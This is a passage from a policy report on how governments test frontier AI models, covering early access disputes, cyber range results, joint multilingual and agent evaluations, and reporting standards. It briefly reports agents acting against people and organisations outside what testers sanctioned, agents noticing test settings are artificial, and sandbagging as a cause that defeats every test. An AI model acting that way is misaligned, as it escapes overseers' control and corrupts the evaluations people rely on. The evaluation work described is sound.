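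The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. The White House did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Reuters saw the reversal as a sign of a softer line on international safety work.

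Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic's models, because the company had already held back Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on early access and put more effort into other work, such as helping British testing firms qualify for government contracts. This would make AISI more useful during the next interruption, but those firms would also need access to models. AISI could also ask each developer for a written agreement on what happens to a test in progress if Washington objects.

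### What AISI found when it had the model

A month after the reversal, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, which used a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike AISI's earlier cyber ranges, the network, called Zero Energy, had no weak path planted for the model to find. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

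GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

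After twelve successes in twelve runs, AISI can be 95% confident that the model would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time, if the runs were independent. A real company might be harder to attack, because Zero Energy had nobody defending it and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI says the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

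At the median price, the 12 runs would have cost about $2,000, which any government could afford. The network was much more expensive to build, but AISI could in principle give a copy to an ally. The ally would still need a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that doesn't refuse to hack, and only OpenAI could provide that.

AISI tested the model for four working days, from 10 to 13 November, a fifth of the time the EU code considers appropriate. Four days were enough because the model succeeded. A failure would have shown much less, since more time or better instructions might have changed the result. The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. These results don't yet show whether OpenAI's models are better at hacking than Anthropic's or Google's, but AISI expects to test other companies' models in future.

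De Zoete wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", and AISI will soon need a harder one. The best models have already beaten Zero Energy, but a country that received it today could still use it to check weaker or open-weight models.

### Premises and safeguards

A tester with an unrestricted model can also do harm by accident. In August 2026 AISI reported an incident that led it to pause its riskiest cyber tests. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agents came from Anthropic and OpenAI and acted against organisations as well as people. Several other testers and developers had similar incidents.

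Several AISI teams, helped by the National Cyber Security Centre, needed until about the end of September to make the changes. For most of that month, AISI therefore could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on the new American models, even if the companies had supplied them. AISI describes this work as the first phase of a longer programme.

AISI can call on a national cyber agency, and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government AI body in the world. An institute with 20 staff and fewer resources should be careful about starting with tests of agents. It could begin with written questions, which need little more than a locked room and some computers without an internet connection. Before testing agents, it would need people who watch each run live and have the authority to stop it.

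Good premises also help a tester get models. A company that lends a version without safeguards will be blamed if something goes wrong, so it has reason to ask where the tester will run it and who will monitor the work. A funder who pays for premises first may find it easier to negotiate access to models later.

### What governments can compel

Neither AISI nor CAISI can order a company to hand over a model, but CAISI has more leverage because it belongs to the government that regulates the companies, buys from them and controls their exports. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, that government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In October, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Companies that get a "voluntary" request from Washington know that the government has other powers over them.

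Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test models sold in Britain. This would help if a company was reluctant, but less so in a dispute like September's, when a company might have had to disobey one of two governments. In such a dispute, the company could avoid that conflict by launching its model later in Britain.

The EU has gone furthest in law. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, set out the powers that the AI Act gives to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI ("GPAI"). If the Office suspected that a model gave serious help with pathogens, it could take these steps:

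1. Demand documents and other information from the developer (Article 91).
2. Evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it (Article 92).
3. Require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model (Article 93).
4. Have the Commission fine a developer that refuses (Article 101).

The Commission can also fine a company that denies it access to a model it wants to evaluate. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' obligations took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

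These strong powers don't give the Office a right to test every model before release. It can evaluate a model when the developer's information is not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, or to investigate a serious risk. The Act applies to models on the European market, so if a company offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the Office probably can't demand access to it.

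To make use of its legal right to a model, the Office also needs held-out test questions and experts, such as virologists, to mark the answers. When Paskov and colleagues wrote in 2024, the Office had not yet settled how it would evaluate models, and they proposed a standing group of independent researchers to set and update the standards. The Office can hire outside experts, which should help, but it would have to find people who don't also depend on the developers for work.

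A small country could copy the EU's law, but its smaller market would give it less leverage. If Kenya threatened to fine a company for refusing a test, the company might stop selling there. Kenya would probably do better to set terms as a customer. A ministry buying a chatbot for the health service can make testing by the national institute a condition of the contract, and several African governments could do this together.

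### Why open-weight models are the exception

Testers don't need permission to evaluate an open-weight model, so CAISI could evaluate DeepSeek V4 without an agreement with its Chinese developer. A tester can run the model on its own computers, which keeps the questions secret, and take as long as it likes. It also gets most of what AL3 offers, because it can read the model's internal calculations and train the safeguards away, but it still has to take the developer's word about the training data.

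The equipment is expensive but affordable. Two standard servers, each with eight chips like the one in Google's enclave pilot, would hold a model with a trillion parameters. Renting them would cost about $1,150 a day, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour. Retraining such a model takes more chips than running it, but a tester can retrain a smaller model with far fewer.

Testing a model only as its developer released it is not enough. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta for checking whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests without accounting for users who remove its safeguards, which they can do cheaply with further training. A national institute can easily do better by testing the model with and without its safeguards and publishing the difference in results.

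The drawback of relying on open-weight models is that an outside tester usually gets them on the day everyone else does, and nobody can recall a model if testing finds a problem. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones, but this lag gives a country without access to closed models time to prepare its tests. Results from AISI or CAISI on today's closed models give it some warning of what anyone may be able to download next year.

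### What the laboratories have

Unlike most governments, developers have complete access to their own models, but they need test questions on dangerous subjects and experts to write them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have to test during development because, under their safety frameworks, the results of dangerous-capability evaluations determine what safeguards a model needs.

Some of the largest developers hold hazardous test material. OpenAI has run SecureBio's held-out virology questions on its own computers, and Anthropic has the nuclear classifier it built with the NNSA. Even these companies depend on outsiders for the most sensitive subjects, since no private company can legally write a good test of classified weapons knowledge by itself. Companies seldom reveal how many hazardous test questions they have or who checked them. When METR tested one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI said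 only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is better than telling METR nothing, but METR had no way to confirm it.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing tests is much harder, because the members are competitors and each would have to trust the others not to train on the questions. A neutral custodian could hold a common set of tests for them, which might be a good use of public money if governments could use the tests too.

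Smaller developers mostly have to rely on public collections such as Inspect Evals, on AILuminate's practice prompts, or on a custodian who will vet them. A start-up with 30 employees can't keep a virologist on staff. If it runs only public tests before releasing a capable open-weight model, it may not know what the model can do. Governments could offer such companies a confidential test before release, and CAISI and AISI are already equipped to do this for some subjects.

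Chinese developers have a growing number of domestic resources. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an international organisation based in Beijing, mentions safety commitments that many Chinese companies have signed and papers from Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. Much of the companies' work concerns the security of AI systems and computing platforms, rather than whether a model could help someone attack another system. Two resources are closer to what testers of dangerous capabilities need. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the second version of a risk management framework for frontier AI in July 2026, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance runs a benchmark called ForesightSafety Bench.

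Western institutes are unlikely to give Chinese developers their secret tests, but they could share their methods and run their own questions on the weights those developers release. They could then privately give each developer enough detail about the results to improve its next model.

### Comparing countries

The World Internet Conference's report also contains one of the few international comparisons of readiness for frontier AI risks. It rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, using five tiers from S (the highest) to D, and treats the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". By that standard, fewer than 40% of the countries, or at most nine, are ready to carry out red-teaming, system-level evaluation and safety audits. Only about a fifth have good control over how companies deploy AI. The report's writers come mainly from Chinese institutions, including the Beijing institute whose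 benchmark it mentions, though one of the project's three leaders is at Cambridge.

The method relies on public documents, so a country would get full credit for a weak benchmark it has published but none for a secret test set, such as AISI's private biology questions. Companies' work also counts towards their country's tier. A country can reach the second-highest tier for red-teaming if its institutions have published red-teaming results and some tests of whole systems or agents, even if its government has never tested a model.

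The World Internet Conference's indicators don't measure whether a government can get unreleased models, and its evidence stops at 31 August 2026, shortly before the dispute over AISI's access. It warns readers not to treat its findings as a ranking, and says that finding no evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove there isn't one. The sample excludes Kenya and represents the EU only through France, Germany and Italy.

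The comparison is therefore good evidence that few countries have published serious tests, but weak evidence about which governments could test a frontier model now. The table below gives more direct evidence on the second point. "Not public" means a government has revealed too little to judge, which is common for secure premises.

| | Test data | Model access | Expertise | Secure premises | Legal power |
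|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US** | Non-public tests and classified knowledge | Five developers, including unreleased models with reduced safeguards | CAISI, other agencies and national laboratories | Classified settings | Testing is voluntary, but the government can restrict who gets a model |
| **UK** | Private science questions; advanced cyber ranges | Early access by goodwill, interrupted in autumn 2026 | AISI, with the national cyber agency | Tightened after the August incident | None |
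| **EU** | Not public | Can demand models on its market in some circumstances | Can appoint independent experts | Not public | Strongest of the seven for testing, with large fines |
| **China** | Domestic benchmarks | Its own developers' models; foreign open-weight models | Research institutes in Beijing and Shanghai | Not public | Rules for public AI services, mostly about content |
| **India** | Open tools through the Trusted AI Commons | Open-weight models; public versions of closed ones | Universities; many languages for red-teaming | Not public | No known power to demand a model |
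| **Singapore** | Private prompts about local harms | Open-weight models; one Google model in an enclave | An experienced testing institute | An enclave for prompts; otherwise not public | Relies on voluntary testing |
| **Kenya** | Public collections such as Inspect Evals | Open-weight models; public versions of closed ones | A member of the Network, which can offer advice and joint tests | Not public | No known power to demand a model; can set terms when it buys |

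## Running the same test in several countries

Most of the Network's members would struggle to test a frontier model thoroughly alone, and even the strongest need someone to check their results. In a joint test, several institutes run the same test on the same model and compare scores. If the scores agree, the result is harder to dismiss as one government's mistake or bias.

### How a joint test works

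Suppose Britain, Japan and Kenya want to know whether a model will help people commit fraud. A full joint test would have six steps:

1. The three institutes agree on what to measure, such as whether the model writes a usable phishing message, and on how to report a result that shows nothing.
2. They fix the prompts, the model version, its settings and the scoring rules.
3. Translators put the prompts into Japanese and Kiswahili, and native speakers check that they make sense locally.
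4. Each institute runs the test on its own computers and keeps full logs.
5. The institutes compare scores.
6. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, they exchange code and logs until they find the cause.

The Network has run three joint exercises, all on models whose weights or scores were hardly secret. In two of them, Singapore ran most or much of the testing for everyone else, so those exercises largely skipped the fourth step.

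### The first exercise: a bug worth six points

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the three public benchmarks they used. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions with no answer, and MMMLU covers 14 languages. The first two were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but the institutes mainly wanted to try out their procedures.

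| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes read each other's code and logs and traced the gap in their GSM8K scores to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different methods of extracting the final answer from its reply. A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if it reaches the length limit before answering or puts the answer in a place the program does not check. If Singapore had tested alone, it would have had no obvious reason to doubt its score of 89.9%.

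The gap on SQuAD2.0 was deliberate. The American team asked the model to reason before answering and refined their instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The British score therefore shows what a casual user might get, and the American score is closer to the best the model can do, which is what a dangerous-capability evaluation needs to measure.

Only the American institute ran MMMLU. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the institute gave it worked examples in English for every language, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

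### The second exercise: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, and every member except the United States took part, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The full results are in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Members produced more than 6,000 new translations.

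Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged across languages. The report does not reveal which model was which. Replies in other languages were usually a little less safe than those in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. Safeguards were weakest against deliberate attacks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these attacks acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

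A third model also judged every reply, and it often disagreed with the human reviewers. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The reply gave practical advice and a legal warning. The judging model accepted the reply because of the warning, while the human reviewer rejected it for helping. The model and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15.0% of Telugu ones, so anyone relying on the model alone could mistake a marking error for a difference between languages.

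Translation and differences in national law caused other problems. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that the translation software kept mixing in Mandarin. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the reviewers applied Canadian law, under which the copyright expired in 2016, so a model that helped would not have been assisting infringement.

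Most of the scores come from a single run, though Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own set-ups. Most languages also had few reviewers. The Network published the datasets through Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing tool, so any institute can reuse them.

### The third exercise: agents

The third exercise, again without the United States, tested agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) dates it to July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in two parts.

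Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as a fake email program. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. The larger, closed model passed about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed about 23%.

These pass rates are a poor guide to how dangerous the agents were, partly because an agent could fail without doing any harm. On some harmless tasks, it failed if it refused or could not use the tools. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which then broke. Some agents also noticed that the setting was artificial. One agreed to invent an identity for a US social security application and described the task as a simulation. Two judging models disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to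 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language. The institutes still learned a good deal about testing agents from the exercise.

The UK, the EU and Australia ran the cyber tests on two open models, using 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from another hacking benchmark, Intercode. They used CAISI's published version of Cybench and ran each task ten times. Then they changed the settings one at a time, including the instructions, the tools and the amount of text the agent could use.

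Most of these changes made little difference. One model ran out of its text allowance on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the allowance barely helped. Repeating the tasks mattered much more. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, so a tester who tried each task once could have reported any of those 45 as beyond the model's ability.

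### Taking part is not the same as testing

A country can contribute a lot to a joint test and still depend on others to run it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each member did in the three exercises. Kenya moved from marking replies to writing tasks and helping to analyse the cyber results, and its staff are named as co-authors. But Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

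Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the computers, data, funding and model access needed to run it. They acknowledge that the division of work does not prove Kenya was unable to repeat the test. Still, a government that wants to judge a model for itself needs practice in doing so. A funder could require each participant to run at least one language or one group of tasks itself, and pay for the computing time. The Kiswahili prompts from the second exercise would be an obvious place for Kenya to start.

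### Singapore and South Korea build the same test twice

The closest thing to a full joint test came from just two members, the Singaporean and Korean institutes. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 12 office and customer-service scenarios together. Each institute then built its own software and ran every scenario ten times on the same three models. They wanted to know whether an agent doing ordinary work, with nobody attacking it, would leak data, for example by copying a password into a welcome email.

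The results differed more than the institutes had hoped. On the six scenarios that Singapore designed, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but 35.0% of Korea's. With 60 runs per institute, the 23-point gap has a 95% interval of about 6 to 41 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. On the Korean scenarios, the two institutes even disagreed about which model did the tasks most accurately.

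Some of the differences probably came from how the countries counted runs. On the Korean scenarios, another model completed everything correctly in 65.4% of Singapore's runs and 50.0% of Korea's. But Singapore excluded eight runs that hit a length limit, and Korea had no such runs. Counting those eight as failures would lower Singapore's figure to 56.7% and remove more than half the gap.

Findings that appeared in both versions of the test deserve more confidence, because agreement between two separately built systems is better evidence than agreement between two runs of the same code. The same model ranked safest in both countries. In one scenario, a pushy customer asks about a delayed laptop and demands the supplier's details. The other two models handled the order correctly in every Singapore run but never kept all the protected information secret. In Korea, they kept it all secret in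 at most a fifth of runs.

The institutes also improved the marking by giving the judging model narrow factual questions, such as whether any email contained an API key (a kind of password for software). In a sample of runs, its answers matched those of human reviewers on 99.3% of these questions in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea.

### Where the common method stops

The Network's July 2026 best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, draws on this kind of experience. It advises testers to score all replies the same way, but allows them to vary the instructions if they want to measure each model's best performance. It also advises them to record the model version, the company serving it and the exact code, because the same model can perform differently on different services.

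The document covers only existing tests that software can mark. It leaves out red-teaming, agents, tests that need expert judgement, how to build a new test and how to interpret the results. It also omits human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with a model than without one. The omitted topics include much of what a government would need to find out whether a model can help make a weapon.

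All three joint exercises used mostly public questions and no biology or weapons tests. This may be because governments agree on a common method only until the data becomes sensitive. The simpler explanation is that the Network began with the easiest part. It says it chose automated tests because new testers will probably run them first, and AISI expects the next guidance to pay particular attention to agents.

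The second explanation fits the document better. Many of the omitted methods have nothing secret about them, and much of the advice would work for a secret virology test. Sensitivity probably explains more about the exercises, because ten governments can share a public benchmark without first agreeing on security. They do work together on more sensitive tests in smaller groups. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before deployment, an example that Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

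The lessons about language will also apply to tests on dangerous subjects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that safety training can work less well when people write in less common languages or mix several. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) To check for this problem with a restricted biology test, the custodian would have to let translators see the questions.

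### What Britain and Canada agreed to exchange

On 13 October 2026, two days after the press reported that AISI would regain early access to American models, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will hold regular exchanges on frontier models' capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They will also work on common security standards and share lessons about making their societies more resilient.

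In the announcement, the two countries firmly commit only to sharing information. They will "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but they do not promise to share test questions or access to models. The staff exchanges are worth funding early, because a Canadian who spent six months inside AISI would probably learn more about testing agents than from any exchange of documents.

Countries may share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance already has secure channels, which saves time. But six of the Network's ten members are outside it, including Japan and Singapore, which have done much of the joint testing. The UK and Canada could write a less sensitive version of each finding for those six.

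### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues consider what even hostile states could safely do together, and identify four risks. Joint work might advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets (such as weaknesses in a power grid), or let a partner do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues judge two areas relatively safe: agreeing on protocols, and developing ways to verify claims about AI systems. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. Shared infrastructure and evaluations are harder cases, though the paper does not say that rivals should avoid them. It covers the risks of cooperation but not the size of the benefits, so it is not enough to determine whether a particular project is worthwhile.

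The table applies the same four risks to the parts of a test.

| What a government might share | What a rival could gain | Sensible policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, log formats and reporting templates | Very little | Share |
| General testing software | Little, if it is already public | Share, and let anyone inspect the code |
| New ways to get a model's best performance | A way to improve its own models | Wait until the method is widely known |
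| Questions about bias or false information | Little, though its developers could train on them | Share those the owner no longer needs to keep secret |
| Secret biology or cyber questions | Dangerous knowledge, and a target for training | Withhold |
| Results for a released open-weight model | Weaknesses it could find for itself | Usually share |
| Results for an unreleased model | An early view of its abilities and weak points | Give a general warning at most |

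The caution in the third row seems justified. On SQuAD2.0, the Americans' extra work on the model's instructions was associated with a score 9 points above Britain's, and a rival could use such a method on any task. But these methods don't stay secret for long. Telling a model to "think step by step" was once a valuable discovery, and some developers now build it into their products.

The US has shared safety methods with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accident, and American officials could explain the devices without revealing how the weapons worked. Sharing scoring rules and log formats is similar, because it makes a rival's tests more reliable without making its models more capable.

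China does not belong to the Network, and no Chinese institution took part in the three exercises. CAISI and DeepSeek tested DeepSeek V4 separately and had no agreed way to find out why their results differed. Researchers cooperate more than governments do. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have co-authored more often with scientists in China than with those in any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

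The Beijing-based World Internet Conference calls for countries to coordinate their model evaluations so that others can compare and review the results. This is only a proposal, but governments could easily try it. A Chinese institute and a Network member could both run the published Mandarin prompts on the same open-weight model, then exchange scores and logs. Both already have the prompts and the weights, so neither would reveal a secret. Chinese reviewers might also catch errors like those Canada found in Cantonese.

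### Why countries should keep some tests separate

If every country uses the same test, they will all repeat its mistakes. A wrong answer key could lead all of them to clear a dangerous model, and a leak would spoil the test for everyone. Separate tests reduce these risks, provided they fail for different reasons.

Suppose any one test has a 20% chance of missing a real danger. The middle column below assumes that the tests fail independently. The last column assumes that half of that 20% risk comes from a cause that defeats every test, such as sandbagging.

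| Separate tests | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second test, though a third still helps if the tests are independent. This is encouraging for governments with few experts, because two or three good virology tests would give them most of the protection of ten. Adding more similar tests will not fix a weakness they all share.

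Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model as dangerous, three independent tests have a 27% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Governments should agree in advance to investigate when results disagree, and should not let anyone pick the result they prefer.

The errors that countries can catch depend on which parts of the test they each produce separately. In the first exercise, the institutes used the same questions with different code, which exposed the fault in the arithmetic scores. That arrangement catches faulty code, but every institute would have inherited any wrong answer in the shared answer key. To catch bad questions, a second group of experts has to write its own.

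However, disagreements between institutes are harder to explain when each uses its own questions. Singapore and Korea got very different scores from identical scenarios. If their scenarios had differed too, they could hardly have told a software problem from a difference in difficulty. Institutes should start with one shared public test, run it on separately written software and fix any problems they find. Each can then write its own secret questions, and rerun the shared test whenever it changes its software.

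## Reporting results from data that outsiders cannot see

Institutes that trust each other can compare secret tests in private. Everyone else must rely on the institutes' published reports, which an institute can make much more believable without publishing any test questions.

### What a report should contain

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance sets out a minimum for any evaluation report. ISED asks testers to publish six things:

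- **Purpose:** the question the test is meant to answer, and the kind of use it covers. A test in which an ordinary user asks once is a poor guide to what a criminal gets by asking in hundreds of ways.
- **Method:** what the tester measured, how it scored the replies, and why that suits the purpose. If a second model did the marking, readers need to know its version, its instructions and how many of its marks people checked.
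- **Model settings:** the exact version and any instructions or settings that could change the score.
- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval for almost every score. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 may be no better.
- **Limits:** where the result might not apply, and whether the test has become too easy to separate good models.
- **Conflicts of interest:** the tester's relationship with the developer.

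A tester can publish nearly all of this about a secret test. The main exception is a method that defeats safeguards, which the tester may have to describe only vaguely.

ISED points readers to a reporting template from CAISI. CAISI has also drafted a guide to automated tests. According to NIST, it covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI's full reports best illustrate its practice. One example is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about an open-weight Chinese model.

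STREAM is a more specialised standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and comes with a three-page template. It is mainly for developers, but outsiders can also use it to judge whether a developer has published enough detail.

| | Canadian minimum | CAISI's GLM-5.2 report | STREAM |
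|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Question and context of use | Compare capabilities, security and safeguards with American and Chinese models | The threat in question, and what score would be worrying |
| Method | Measure, scoring, and origin of the questions | Describes each benchmark and whether it is public | Number and type of questions, answer key, marking, and a sample question |
| Model settings | Version, settings and instructions | Version, hardware, budgets, and which safeguards were on | Version, safeguards, and efforts to get the best performance |
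| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals | Error margins on nearly all capability scores | Number of runs and the spread of scores |
| Limits | Where the result may not apply | Notes on individual tests | Comparison with human experts, and what would change the conclusion |
| Conflicts of interest | Relationship with the developer | No statement | Mostly obvious, since developers report on their own models |

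CAISI's report is strongest on test settings. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that the set-up worked. It also used the developer's instructions for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5–10% lower without them. These steps make it hard to argue that CAISI made the model look bad by running it carelessly.

Its weakest point is conflicts of interest. CAISI has no stake in Z.ai, but it belongs to a department that promotes American AI. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick: "The report is clear that American AI dominates". That doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong, but foreign readers will have noticed the department's interest, so CAISI might as well disclose it.

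STREAM is probably the best starting point for reporting a secret biology test because it includes questions about the threat and human experts. A government tester should add the Canadian line on conflicts of interest.

### Evidence that the test is what the tester says it is

A complete report can still be false. A tester could drop inconvenient questions after seeing the replies, or describe a better test than the one it ran. Several further measures make such misreporting harder.

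The cheapest safeguard is for the institute to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its test file before it tests the model. The fingerprint is a code computed from the file, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 version. Nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the code or find a second file that produces the same code. If the institute later shows the file to a foreign institute, the visitors can compute the code themselves and confirm that the file has not changed.

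The file should include the answer key, the scoring rule and the score that would count as dangerous. Otherwise the tester could change the threshold without changing the questions.

Short answers need a long random string added to each entry before it is fingerprinted. Otherwise, anyone could fingerprint A, B, C and D and see which one matched the institute's fingerprint for a four-option question. If each question has its own fingerprint, the institute can later reveal ten questions without exposing the other 290.

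A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the questions are good, or that the tester ran them on the model named in the report. A dishonest institute could fingerprint ten different tests and report only the one that gave the result it wanted. The institute should therefore publish each fingerprint with the names of the model and evaluation it belongs to, and account for every fingerprint it publishes.

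Sample questions help specialists judge whether a test is relevant and hard enough, but an institute will naturally choose its best ones. It can avoid this problem by fingerprinting all 300 questions and then using a public lottery draw to choose which ten to release. Even if all ten are sound, a reader can be 95% confident only that no more than about a quarter of the 300 are faulty. Releasing many more would increase the risk of contamination. If the questions are hazardous, only vetted readers should see the random sample.

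The best way to check that an institute reported its score honestly is to have a second institute repeat the test. The repeat can also expose mistakes in how the first institute ran the test, but not errors in an answer key that both institutes use. The choice of second institute matters because agreement from a close ally may not persuade a rival.

The last measure is to publish questions after the institute retires them. Anyone can then look for errors and use the fingerprints to confirm that these were the questions in the test. Publication comes too late to change the decision that the test informed, and some virology questions may never be safe to publish. But the institute has a good reason to check its questions now if it expects outsiders to read them in three years.

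### Grading a rival's models

Audiences are hardest to convince when national testers evaluate a rival country's models. CAISI and AISI have both published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, using different amounts of secret material. The table counts only capability tests.

| Evaluation | Tests | Unpublished tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 8 benchmarks | None | Behind leading American models on cyber and software tasks |
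| CAISI on DeepSeek V4, May 2026 | 9 benchmarks | 2 | About 8 months behind overall |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 9 benchmarks | 1 | Level with models released 6 months earlier overall, and 4 months earlier on cyber |
| AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks, plus cyber ranges | Number not given | 4 to 7 months behind on cyber |
| Joint test of Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 benchmark and 1 cyber range | The range | Well behind the best American models on cyber |

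In its Kimi K2 evaluation, CAISI used eight public tests, including Cybench, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench Verified. Another institute could therefore check the results, though contamination could have raised any of the scores. Kimi K2 scored 40.0% on Cybench, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but beat GPT-5 on a set of school mathematics problems, by 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI gave no error margins in its table of scores but included them in later reports.

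The two unpublished tests in the DeepSeek V4 evaluation were PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating software between programming languages, and the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that a few outsiders may have seen. DeepSeek V4 trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by only one point on GPQA (90% against 91%), but by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2.

CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5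 would have about a 93% chance.

CAISI gave each of five subjects equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine listed. Its semi-private dataset may therefore have counted as much as all three mathematics tests together. CAISI could show how much the unpublished tests affect the lag by publishing the figure with and without them.

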